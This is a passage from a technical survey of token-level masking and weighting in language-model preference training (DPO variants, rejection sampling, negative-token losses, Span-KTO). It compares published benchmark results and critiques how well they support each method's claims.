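TGDPO first runs plain DPO to the end and takes each token's implicit reward, *g*<sub>t</sub>, from the resulting model. A second run gives each token a weight of 1 + α*g*<sub>t</sub> in a chosen answer and 1 − α*g*<sub>t</sub> in a rejected one. If α*g*<sub>t</sub> is 0.4, for example, the weight is 1.4 in a chosen answer and 0.6 in a rejected one. A dispreferred token in a chosen answer gets a weight below 1, but as long as the weight is positive, training still makes the token more likely, only more slowly. Zhu and colleagues write instead that such a token would gradually become less likely.

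With Llama 3 8B, TGDPO scored 34.3% on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 30.4%. When Zhu and colleagues kept training until the loss stopped falling, DPO dropped to 17.9% and SimPO to 2.4%, while TGDPO stayed at 34.3%. Developers normally avoid this drop by stopping early, so TGDPO improves reliability more than the best achievable score.

T-REG looks different, because it leaves the DPO loss intact and adds a second term that rewards tokens with good scores. Its gradient turns out to have the same form. Writing *g*<sub>t</sub> now for T-REG's score, which comes from prompting the model to improve or worsen the answer, the total push on each token is

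$$\text{chosen: } +\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,(1+\alpha g_t), \qquad \text{rejected: } -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,(1-\alpha g_t)$$

These are TGDPO's weights, but the pair's weight comes from the full, unweighted margin, as in the stop-gradient loss above. The scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and Zhou and colleagues tried values of α up to 0.5, so no token's push changes by more than a quarter. Their results for Llama 3 8B show how much the details matter:

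| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0% | 46.0% | 35.9% |
| T-REG | 50.8% | 51.1% | 40.3% |
| T-REG without the pair's weight on the added term | 48.0% | 46.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO plus ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answer | 46.0% | 43.4% | 32.7% |

Without the pair's weight, the added term still applies at full strength to pairs that the policy already separates, and nearly all the gain disappears. It therefore matters if a masking method changes this weight as a side effect.

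### Weights that change during training

SePO and TGDPO score the tokens once. Se-DPO recalculates the weights at every step, since the implicit rewards keep shifting while the policy learns. Its derivation minimises the noise in the margin for a fixed amount of signal, which gives a weight proportional to the size of the token's true reward divided by the variance of its noise:

$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

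Neither quantity is known, so Zhao and colleagues substitute the size of the current implicit reward and the reference model's entropy, and train a small network to combine them into a weight for each token. They then divide each weight by the answer's average weight, so that the weights always average 1 and the network can't lower the loss by shrinking them all.

Se-DPO's formula uses the size of the reward and ignores its sign, which makes it nearly the opposite of a sign-agreement mask when a chosen token has become much less likely. A mask based on the current implicit reward would drop that token, while Se-DPO can give it a large weight and raise its probability again.

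Zhao and colleagues compared the method with weights frozen after the first few steps and with TGDPO, using two reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, to label the pairs. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Arena-Hard, PairRM | MT-Bench, PairRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM | MT-Bench, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.4% | 8.0 | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Frozen weights | 31.2% | 8.0 | 38.3% | 8.1 |
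| TGDPO | 34.3% | 8.0 | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 42.6% | 7.4 | 43.3% | 6.9 |

The frozen weights are a weak baseline because they come from the noisiest part of training. TGDPO takes its rewards from a finished run, and its gap to Se-DPO is smaller. On two smaller models, TGDPO and Se-DPO each scored higher in two of the four comparisons on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

Zhao and colleagues do not explain the large fall in MT-Bench scores. The method is also sensitive to when the weighting starts. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 28.8% on Arena-Hard when the weights were introduced after 4% of the steps, with plain DPO used until then. It scored 22.1% when they were applied from the start and 22.8% when they were introduced after 20% of the steps, both slightly below plain DPO.

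### Why chosen answers become less likely

DPO rewards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and this gap can widen while both log-probabilities fall. Suppose both answers start at −20, and training lowers the chosen one to −25 and the rejected one to −60. At β = 0.1 the margin is 3.5, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.03, even though the chosen answer is now about 150 times less likely. Liu and colleagues saw both implicit rewards fall when they ran DPO on a summarisation dataset. *GAW-PO* cites several earlier studies that found the same thing, and the effect is strongest when the two answers differ in only a few tokens.

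One reason is that a token's log-probability can fall without limit but cannot rise above zero. A chosen token with a probability of 50% can gain at most log 2, or 0.69, so most of a large margin has to come from lowering the log-probability of the rejected answer. The other reason is the text that both answers share, whose effect depends on whether it comes before or after the first difference.

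Both bee sentences open with "Bees pollinate plants and are". These tokens and their contexts are identical, so DPO's upward and downward pushes on them cancel exactly. After that the contexts differ. The word "that" follows "insects" in the chosen answer and "birds" in the rejected one, but the policy uses many of the same parameters to predict it in both. Suppose its probability is 90% in the chosen answer and 50% in the rejected one and, for simplicity, that a single shared parameter controls both. The upward push on that parameter is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the downward push is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The net push is −0.4, so "that" becomes less likely in the chosen answer too.

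A mask that drops "that" from the rejected answer leaves only the +0.1. This is the clearest case for masking in DPO. Masking requires knowing which rejected tokens overlap with the chosen answer, and matching words isn't enough. In an arithmetic example from *GAW-PO*, the wrong number in the rejected answer also appears, correctly, elsewhere in the chosen one, so word matching would exempt the error from the penalty.

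GAW-PO compares gradients instead. It calculates the score *s*<sub>t</sub> of each rejected token as the dot product between the token's gradient and the chosen answer's, or the average gradient of all the chosen answers in the dataset if that product is larger. The weight is

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_j |s_j|}\right)$$

Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. When used to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs, GAW-PO beat DPO by an average of 0.97 points over 11 benchmarks, and beat the best competing method by 0.65. As β got smaller, which allows the policy to move further from the reference model, DPO deteriorated sharply while GAW-PO kept improving.

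Some of this may not come from telling tokens apart. The fraction in the formula lies between −1 and 1, so every rejected token has a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, and even the most harmful token gets a weaker penalty than in DPO. When the chosen and rejected responses share an opening, its tokens no longer cancel, because they have a weight of 1 in the chosen response and at most 0.73 in the rejected one. Training therefore always pushes the opening's probability up. Giving every rejected token a weight of 0.5 would have the same general effect without using gradients to set the weights, and would be a useful control.

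The sign-agreement mask has a stronger form of this effect on shared openings. A scorer that reads from left to right gives the opening the same scores in both answers, so with a plain threshold, the mask keeps the good tokens only in the chosen answer and the bad ones only in the rejected answer. Training then raises the probability of "Bees pollinate plants and are", which may be useful, but it also widens the margin without training the policy to distinguish the answers. If the opening alone adds 1 to the margin, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27, and the gradients for "flying" and "feathered" are about half as large. Masking the shared opening out of both answers avoids this.

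A mask also cannot guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely. The loss still depends only on a difference, so the kept chosen tokens can become less likely as long as the kept rejected ones fall further. In plain DPO, a drop in a chosen token's probability narrows the margin and raises the loss, but once the token is masked, the drop has no effect on the loss. Masking also removes the token from the comparison with the reference model, which DPO uses in place of a KL penalty. SparsePO has separate KL weights, which can still hold tokens close to the reference model when their reward is masked.

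For the same reason, a rising reward curve can be misleading. Liu and colleagues report that the chosen reward rose under TIS-DPO, but they plot the weighted reward, which can rise while the answer as a whole becomes less likely. Anyone training with a mask should track the plain log-probability of the whole chosen answer and, separately, of the masked tokens.

Another common remedy is to add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer. Zhou and colleagues found that this lowered the scores (last row of their table). They suspect that it reinforces the weaker parts of the chosen answer along with the good ones. Restricting the added loss to high-scoring tokens would avoid that, and T-REG's second term does something similar.

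### Hard masks or soft weights

The methods differ mainly in how far they depart from equal weights:

| Method | Source of the weights | Chosen token | Rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SePO | A small model trained with DPO | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| ConfPO | The policy's probabilities | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| SparsePO | A network trained with the policy | 0 or more | 0 or more |
| TIS-DPO | Two contrasting models | 0.61 to 4.48 | 0.22 to 1.65 |
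| TGDPO | A finished DPO run | 1 + α*g*<sub>t</sub> | 1 − α*g*<sub>t</sub> |
| T-REG | One model with two prompts | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Se-DPO | The policy's implicit reward and the reference model's entropy | 1 on average | 1 on average |
| GAW-PO | Gradients calculated before training | 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 |

The weights in the table are those before any division by length, and T-REG's assume the largest α that its developers tried.

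A soft weight is safer than a hard mask when the scores are noisy. If a scorer wrongly marks a good chosen token as bad, a hard mask removes it completely, while a weight of 0.75 reduces its contribution by a quarter. Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of method on Llama 3 8B with the same data. On Arena-Hard, T-REG, which makes small adjustments, scored 4.4 points above DPO, while SePO, which uses hard selection, scored 2.8 points below it. Zhou and colleagues developed T-REG themselves, and SePO also lacks a reference model, so the gap isn't due to hard masking alone.

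Soft weights also suit mathematics and code, where SePO was weakest and SparsePO's learned masks kept most of the tokens. Structured output, such as a form with fixed fields, is harder because a few values determine whether the answer is right, and the preferred and rejected responses share everything else. Zhao and colleagues list a 2026 method designed for structured output, TAB-PO, which adds a barrier that adapts to each token.

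A hard mask makes sense when a label is reliable but its magnitude means little, as with errors that people have marked by hand. Only a weight of zero stops DPO from reinforcing a false statement in a chosen answer, since even a weight of 0.6 teaches the error when repeated over thousands of pairs. Hard masks can also save computation when the policy is large and the scorer is small. Hard masks and graded weights can be combined. The few tokens that a tested scorer or a person has clearly marked get a weight of zero, the rest get a modest range of weights, and the pair's weight is computed from the full margin so that masking doesn't change it.

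## Masking in rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning

Rejection sampling is the easiest of the three methods to mask. Its training stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, whose loss is already a sum over tokens, so there is no margin or value function that a mask could disrupt. But the loss includes no rejected answers, so the sign-agreement mask can only drop bad text from good answers. Its other half, which protects good text in bad answers, doesn't apply.

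### A good answer with one false clause

Li and colleagues at Alibaba sample eight answers at a time, using both the policy and the reference model to keep training stable. A reward model picks the best answer by its sequence reward. The trainer then scores that answer's tokens and fine-tunes the policy only on those above the baseline *b*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} m_t\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \beta K_t\big), \qquad m_t = \mathbb{1}[r_t > b]$$

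*K*<sub>t</sub> is the KL divergence from the reference model at position *t*. The printed formula applies the mask to the KL penalty too, so no term directly keeps a masked token's probability near its original value.

Suppose the best of eight answers is "Bees live in hives, have eight legs and make honey." Bees have six legs, but the other seven answers were worse. If "eight" and "legs" score below the baseline and everything else scores above it, the mask keeps 10 of the 12 tokens, counting punctuation. Training on the masked answer doesn't teach the policy to write "eight" after "have", but it doesn't discourage the word either.

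Training can still make a masked error less likely if the policy gets the fact right in other answers. Suppose the policy writes "six" 70% of the time and "eight" 30%, and the number of legs has no effect on which answers the reward model picks. Plain fine-tuning on the kept answers would leave the split at 70 to 30. With "eight" masked, the policy trains only on "six" at that position, and since the probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of "six" lowers that of "eight". If the policy always writes "eight", there is no correct word to train on and the error stays. As in PPO, the scorer's mistakes carry over to the policy. If the scorer wrongly marks "six" as bad, the policy learns "eight".

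### Learning from the text after an error

The policy still learns to write "and make honey" after text that says bees have eight legs, which is harmless. But if the answer continued "so they are related to spiders", a scorer might reward the clause for following logically, and the policy would then learn to build on a false premise. If the answer instead corrected itself, the policy would learn something useful.

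Several developers of agents and reasoning models create this last case on purpose, to teach a model to recover from errors without teaching it to make them. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to answer, criticise its answer and revise it, and masks the first answer when it is wrong. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) masks deliberate wrong turns by an agent that searches long videos, and *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) masks an agent's mistaken thoughts and actions.

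*SWE-Lego* (2026) measures the benefit of masking for agents that fix software bugs. A program searches the recorded runs for error messages from the terminal and masks the agent's step that caused each one. It ignores errors from reproducing a bug or running tests, since those are a normal part of fixing bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs with tests, masking raised the share of bugs fixed from 40.2% to 42.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 50.4% to 52.6% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

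*Physics of Language Models* (2024) found it unnecessary to mask mistakes in the training data. The researchers pretrained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems with mistakes inserted into the solutions. In each mistake, a step began to calculate a quantity that couldn't yet be determined, and a special marker then cancelled the attempt. With a 50% chance of a mistake at each step, average accuracy was 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it, compared with 91.8% for models trained on error-free solutions.

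That experiment is a poor guide to preference data for two reasons. A retraction followed every mistake, whereas nothing in the bee answer corrects the eight legs. The researchers also chose the mistakes at random, so training didn't make any particular one likely. A policy's own mistakes tend to recur, and training on them makes them more frequent.

### Sampling the bad part again

The trainer can have the policy write a replacement for a false clause instead of masking it. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does this one sentence at a time. Its model answers questions from retrieved passages and cites them. Automatic checks test whether the answer contains each expected fact, whether each sentence's citations support it, and whether each citation is needed. Each check gives a reward of +0.2 or −0.2.

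The search keeps eight partial answers. The model writes two possible next sentences for each, and the eight highest-scoring results of the sixteen go forward. The best finished answer becomes training data. An answer with a bad second sentence therefore usually drops out before the model writes a third, and the policy never has to learn good text in a bad context. For comparison, the researchers also sampled sixteen whole answers and kept the best by the same total reward. They trained Llama 2 7B both ways:

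| Test and measure | Before | Best whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, expected facts included | 35.6% | 38.0% | 40.1% |
| ASQA, sentences supported by their citations | 74.8% | 74.9% | 76.7% |
| ASQA, citations that help | 68.0% | 68.5% | 74.4% |
| ELI5, expected facts included | 12.0% | 11.6% | 11.7% |
| ELI5, sentences supported by their citations | 49.7% | 54.1% | 58.8% |
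| ELI5, citations that help | 45.7% | 49.0% | 55.0% |

ASQA consists of ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5 mostly of "why" and "how" questions. Sentence-by-sentence selection also did better on a third set, where answers are lists, though both versions included fewer of the expected facts there than the model did before training. On expert questions that the training data didn't cover, 63.5% of sentences were supported with sentence-by-sentence selection, compared with 57.9% with whole-answer selection. A separate measure of factual accuracy barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.9%.

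The main tests use the same automatic checks as the rewards, so part of the gain may come from fitting those checks. When Huang and colleagues removed the two citation rewards and trained on ASQA alone, the share of supported sentences fell from 77.7% to 49.5%, while answers got longer and included slightly more of the expected facts. Finer selection makes the policy follow the reward more closely, so the policy also neglects what the reward doesn't measure.

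Checks on single sentences avoid the problem of scoring partial answers, but ordinary preference data has no such checks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, used an ordinary reward model instead. Their method, CARDS, improves answers as the model writes them and doesn't train the model, but its output could serve as fine-tuning data. A segment ends when the entropy of the next token crosses a threshold, or after about 32 tokens. The reward model then scores the whole answer so far, *s*, and the program accepts the new segment with probability

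$$\min\left(1,\; e^{(s-\tau)/\beta}\right)$$

The required score τ rises as the answer gets longer. A segment that scores at least τ always passes, and one that scores β below τ passes 37% of the time. After a rejection, the model writes another segment from the same point.

CARDS took 76 minutes to generate 100 answers with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, while picking the best of 20 whole answers took 235 minutes. CARDS is faster because it discards segments rather than entire answers. GPT-4 rated the Llama answers 6.28 for CARDS and 5.80 for best-of-20. With a Mistral model, the ratings were 7.65 and 7.45.

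The CARDS developers report that ordinary reward models stay accurate on segments that end at high-entropy points. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Yin and colleagues, in which PPO with an ordinary reward model's scores for such segments left the policy worse than it was before. A wrong score does less harm in CARDS, where rejecting a good segment wastes a few dozen tokens, than in PPO, where a wrong reward changes the policy.

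Resampling has an advantage over masking because it replaces the false word with a correct one, but it works only if the policy can produce that word. If the policy writes "six" 30% of the time, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight attempts will include it. At 5%, the chance is 34%. The policy also has to rewrite everything after the false clause, whereas masking requires no extra generation. A sensible compromise would be to resample the spans that a scorer marks as clearly bad and mask those that are still bad after several attempts.

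### Pushing bad tokens down

The other remedy is to add a term that lowers the probability of the bad tokens. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, fine-tuned a model this way with FIGA, which takes its token labels from ChatGPT's light edits to the model's weak answers. With *G* for the good tokens in the revised answer and *B* for the bad ones in the original, the core of the loss is

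$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \sum_{t \in G} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{t \in B} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

FIGA scored 3.2 points higher than the model it started from and 1.8 points higher than PPO in its developers' tests. But it did worse than PPO in the later TLCR comparison.

The second sum has no lower limit. With equal weights, cutting a bad token's probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces the loss as much as raising a good token's from 1% to 100%, and a further cut to 0.0001% reduces it by the same amount. *Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization* (2026) proves, for models that design molecules, that one negative weight on an unbounded loss leaves the total with no lower limit, while weights of zero or more keep it from falling below zero. In its experiments with negative weights, the training loss fell below zero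 and kept falling.

*As Simple as Fine-tuning* (2024) traces the resulting collapse to the gradient. As in the analysis behind ConfPO, training pushes a token's raw output score, or logit, by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. The push therefore shrinks as training makes a token more likely and grows as training makes it less likely.

An older alternative, the unlikelihood loss −log(1 − *p*), reverses this. Its gradient on the token's logit is *p*, so it shrinks as the token becomes rare and is largest on tokens the policy is sure of. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that this can destroy basic habits such as punctuation when ordinary tokens are treated as bad. A span labeller that marks the comma inside a false clause would cause this problem.

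Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, kept the reference model from DPO and dropped the chosen answer. Their loss, NPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

It can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the policy's probability drops below the reference model's. The table compares the downward push on the logit of a single bad token. For NPO, β is 1 and the reference model gives the token 50%:

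| Current probability | Lowering log *p* | Unlikelihood | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The NPO paper tests the loss on unlearning, where a model must forget biographies of invented authors. Lowering the log-probability directly soon destroyed the model's general abilities and left it writing gibberish. With NPO, the model wrote more sensible text and could forget half of the biographies, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. These experiments suppressed whole answers, and suppressing a few bad words in a good answer should need a much weaker penalty.

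Even a bounded penalty on a wrong word doesn't train the policy to produce the right one. Penalizing "eight" raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the token that was already the next most likely gains the most. If that token is "four", the new answer is still wrong.

### Training on users' reactions

The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) has the fullest comparison of imitating, down-weighting, dropping and discouraging bad text. Its labels come from users' reactions, not a reward model. Senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant in their daily work, and their next message often showed what they thought of its last response. "Start over" is negative, as is pasting in an error message that appeared after the assistant's change. "Do it", in reply to a plan, is positive. A new request with no comment on the previous work is usually neutral.

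Qwen-Plus, a language model, labelled 535,737 rounds in 125,528 conversations. It had to quote the user's words as evidence, choose neutral when in doubt, and record separately whether the user's complaint was fair. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Most negative labels were for mistakes in carrying out the work (57%) or misunderstandings (21%), but 9% were for omissions, which labels based on edits tend to miss.

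Each labelled response forms one span, however many actions it includes. The Qwen team trained on these spans in three ways. Plain fine-tuning ignores the labels and imitates everything. Weighted fine-tuning multiplies each token's loss by 1.2 in positive spans, 1.0 in neutral spans and 0.8 in negative spans, so the policy still imitates failed work, but a little less.

The third method, Span-KTO, adapts Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a relative of DPO that needs only good and bad examples and not pairs. It adds up the log-ratios in each positive or negative span *S*<sub>k</sub> and subtracts a reference point *z*, a moving average of the same sum over recent spans:

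$$a_k = \sum_{t \in S_k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - z, \qquad \ell_k = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\, \sigma(\beta a_k) & \text{positive span} \\ -\lambda_l\, \sigma(-\beta a_k) & \text{negative span} \end{cases}$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of positive spans and lowers that of negative ones. It is bounded, and its gradient is largest when a span is close to the reference point.

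The bound gives less protection than it seems to, because the reference point moves. If each token in a 1,000-token negative span has become a third less likely, the log-ratios add up to about −400. With β at 0.01 and *z* fixed at zero, the span would get only 7% of the maximum push. But about 85% of the labelled spans are negative, so if the other negative spans have fallen just as far and the positive ones haven't changed, *z* is about −340. The span is then only 60 below the reference point and still gets 92% of the maximum.

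Neutral tokens can therefore help keep the model's language intact. Span-KTO trains on them with the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which rises if the policy starts to lose the ability to write normal code and explanations. The Qwen team's stated reason is that neutral text carries no preference but is still worth learning from. Dropping it would have discarded about three quarters of the rounds. The text is probably better than its label suggests, since satisfied users tend to move straight on to the next request. In a neutral zone around a reward model's baseline, by contrast, "neutral" means that the score is too weak to trust.

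| Training | Average of three SWE-bench tests | SWE-bench Verified | Aone-bench | OctoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.8% | 54.2% | 14.8% | 62.3% |
| Weighted | 44.4% | 55.2% | between the other two | 67.0% |
| Span-KTO | 47.8% | 59.8% | 28.1% | 67.4% |

Aone-bench is an internal set of software tasks, and OctoBench tests whether an agent follows the instructions of the system it runs in. On tasks the agent didn't solve, Span-KTO also raised a judge's scores over plain training, by 34.5% for efficiency and 26.5% for communication.

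The result most relevant to masks comes from varying the weight on negative tokens in weighted fine-tuning:

| Weight on negative tokens | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three SWE-bench tests | 37.2% | 35.1% | 44.4% | 41.8% |

Masking negative spans completely, with a weight of 0, scored 4.6 points lower than imitating everything. The Qwen team concludes that even negative spans contain useful text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a weight of 0.5 keeps more of the text and scored even lower, so some of the variation may be noise between training runs. In Span-KTO, by contrast, more weight on the negative spans improved the average, from 40.5% at λ<sub>l</sub> = 0.3 to 41.3% at 0.6 and 42.2% at 1.0. These figures come from the first pass through the data. The 47.8% in the main results is the best score within two passes, so most of the advantage over plain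 training appeared in the second pass.

Span-KTO beat the hard mask by more than 10 points with the same labels. Besides discouraging negative spans, it replaced imitation of the positive spans with a preference loss and added a reference model. Running Span-KTO with λ<sub>l</sub> set to zero would show how much of the gain came from discouraging negative spans.

The hard mask's poor result seems to contradict *SWE-Lego*, where masking errors gained about two points. The size of the masked unit may explain the difference. *SWE-Lego* masks a single step that produced an error message, while a negative label in the Qwen data removes a whole response, including any correct file reads and sound edits the agent made before the mistake. A user who writes "the height is still not restricted" has found one fault in a response that may contain dozens of good actions. Nobody has yet used the user's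 complaint to find the faulty step and mask or discourage only that step.

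## Testing what the mask contributed

A masked run may beat an unmasked one because of the token scores, but the mask also reduces the amount of text the policy trains on, changes the size of each update, and gives some answers more weight than others. Li and colleagues at Alibaba tried one mask with all three training methods, so theirs is the broadest experiment to examine.

### The adaptive mask on twelve benchmarks

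Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, with DPO, PPO and rejection sampling, each with and without the mask. They trained their reward model on HelpSteer and on PRM800K, a collection of maths solutions in which people had labelled each step. The training prompts came from the same two datasets. The policy generated new answers throughout training, and the researchers kept updating the reference model.

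The benchmarks cover Chinese (C-Eval, C3), knowledge and reading (MMLU, CommonsenseQA, RACE), reasoning (ARC, BBH, HellaSwag, WinoGrande), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). In the first version of the paper, the BBH and HellaSwag scores are identical for every model, and the printed averages don't match the twelve printed scores. It seems most likely that the HellaSwag scores overwrote the BBH scores, which would explain both problems. The BBH row below therefore gives values calculated from the printed averages and the other eleven scores.

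| Score (%) | Base | DPO | DPO, masked | PPO | PPO, masked | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 75.6 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 79.1 |
| C3 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| MMLU | 66.3 | 66.2 | 66.4 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 70.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| RACE | 87.0 | 87.4 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
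| ARC, challenge set | 84.9 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.7 | 84.7 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| ARC, easy set | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| BBH, reconstructed | 84.5 | 79.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 72.2 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag | 81.7 | 81.5 | 81.7 | 80.6 | 81.7 | 80.3 | 81.6 |
| WinoGrande | 62.8 | 63.2 | 62.8 | 62.8 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 87.6 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 88.3 | 84.5 | 88.0 |
| HumanEval | 56.3 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 56.3 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
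| **Average** | 79.45 | 80.26 | 81.10 | 79.23 | 80.44 | 78.61 | 80.52 |

Masking raised the average by 0.84 points for DPO, 1.21 for PPO and 1.91 for rejection sampling. The 1.3% improvement in the paper's abstract is the mean of these three gains.

BBH and HumanEval account for about 93% of masking's gain under DPO, with 62% from BBH and 31% from HumanEval. All the HumanEval scores are multiples of 1/160, so the difference there is five problems, 119 solved with masking and 114 without. Even if the masked policy solved every problem that the unmasked one did and five more, a sign test would put the chance of such a one-sided result without any real effect at 6%. Most of the BBH gain comes from plain DPO lowering the score from 84.5% to 79.0%, while masked DPO finished at 85.3%.

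| Method | Gain from masking | Part that only restores the base model's average | Average gain on the ten tests other than BBH and HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.84 | 0 | 0.07 |
| PPO | 1.21 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Rejection sampling | 1.91 | 0.84 | 1.65 |

The other two methods gained from the mask on more of the tests, but without it both averaged below the 79.45% of the model they started from. Masking therefore partly repaired damage that training had done. Almost anything that keeps a policy closer to its starting model can do this, so a random mask, a lower learning rate or stopping earlier might have recovered as much.

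The scores above the base model are harder to dismiss. With masked rejection sampling, MMLU rose from 66.3% to 70.1%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions gives each score a standard error of only 0.4 points. The policy can't have learned many exam facts from its own answers, so it probably became better at using what it knew or answering in the expected form. Li and colleagues report one score per method, without repeated runs or a random mask, so the gain could come from the token scores, from training on less text, or from a lucky run.

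### Win rate, hallucination, forgetting and stability

Li and colleagues also tested the policies on 1,000 items from HelpSteer and PRM800K. Three annotators and GPT-4 voted on each item, and a labelling expert settled any ties. Masking typically raised the win rate by about 10%. The standard error of a win rate on 1,000 items is about 1.6 points, so the choice of items is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

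But those items came from the same datasets as the reward model's training data and the policy's prompts. The result shows masking helped on familiar kinds of request, where the reward model should perform best. Li and colleagues call the items adversarial, but their description of the selection process doesn't explain why. The results combine human and GPT-4 votes and omit the length of the answers, which often influences AI judges.

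The claim about hallucination has the least support, because none of the tests counts false statements in freely written answers. Most of the twelve benchmarks are multiple choice, so they measure whether a model can recognise a right answer. A model can do that well and still invent facts when it writes a paragraph.

The evidence that masking reduced forgetting is stronger. Rejection sampling lowered the GSM8K score from 88.4% to 84.5%, while the score with the mask was 88.0%. But masking did not prevent forgetting entirely, since the masked policy still scored about seven points below the base model on BBH.

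Li and colleagues cite a steadier training loss as evidence of stability, but a mask can steady the loss without choosing good tokens. If each token adds independent noise of equal variance to DPO's margin, keeping any 30% of the tokens cuts the margin's standard deviation to √0.3, or about 55%, of its former value. Evidence of stability would have to come from the policy, for example how much its scores differ between repeated runs.

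### Masking frequent words without a reward model

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, built a mask from token counts alone. They counted the tokens in the chosen and rejected answers of the first 4,000 training pairs and masked every token type that made up more than 0.2% of the combined text. (A type is a vocabulary entry, so "the" is one type however often it appears.) With the Llama 3 tokenizer, this masks 50 types, mostly punctuation, formatting and words such as "the", "and" and "is". Both Saini and colleagues and Li and colleagues abbreviate their method to ADPO, so we call this one frequency-masked DPO.

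In the rejected bee sentence, the mask would drop "and", "are", "that" and the full stop, and keep "feathered", "birds", "bark", "pollinate" and "plants". It would treat a chosen answer the same way. The neutral zone in the earlier example also dropped "and", "are" and "that", along with "plants". Part of the gain from a mask built from reward scores may therefore come from dropping words that could have been found with a simple count.

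The method is based on the idea that frequent words appear in both answers and are little help in telling which is better. Saini and colleagues checked this by editing answers from a dataset of human comparisons and scoring the results with an existing reward model. The model's choices matched the human ones 67.8% of the time on full answers and 51.7% on the frequent words alone, barely better than guessing. Agreement was 61.4% after deleting the frequent words and 56.7% after deleting the same number of tokens at random.

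They then trained two models, each on pairs of its own answers, ranked by a reward model that was not used to make the mask. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4.1 mini judged those on Arena-Hard, both with a correction for length. TDPO, in the table, is DPO with a KL term added for each token.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
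|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 48.50% | 32.8% | 47.80% | 51.6% |
| TDPO | 50.00% | 35.0% | 49.90% | 53.0% |
| DPO | 50.43% | 34.9% | 49.72% | 52.1% |
| SePO | 50.70% | 35.1% | 50.60% | 52.3% |
| SparsePO | 51.40% | 35.4% | 51.10% | 52.6% |
| TGDPO | 52.00% | 35.2% | 51.40% | 52.8% |
| Frequency-masked DPO | 53.06% | 36.5% | 52.78% | 53.4% |

The word count outscored three methods that estimate or learn which tokens matter in every column, but it beat the best competitor by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. Most of the scores have uncertainties of 0.5 to 0.7 points, and the paper doesn't specify whether these come from repeated training or from the test prompts.

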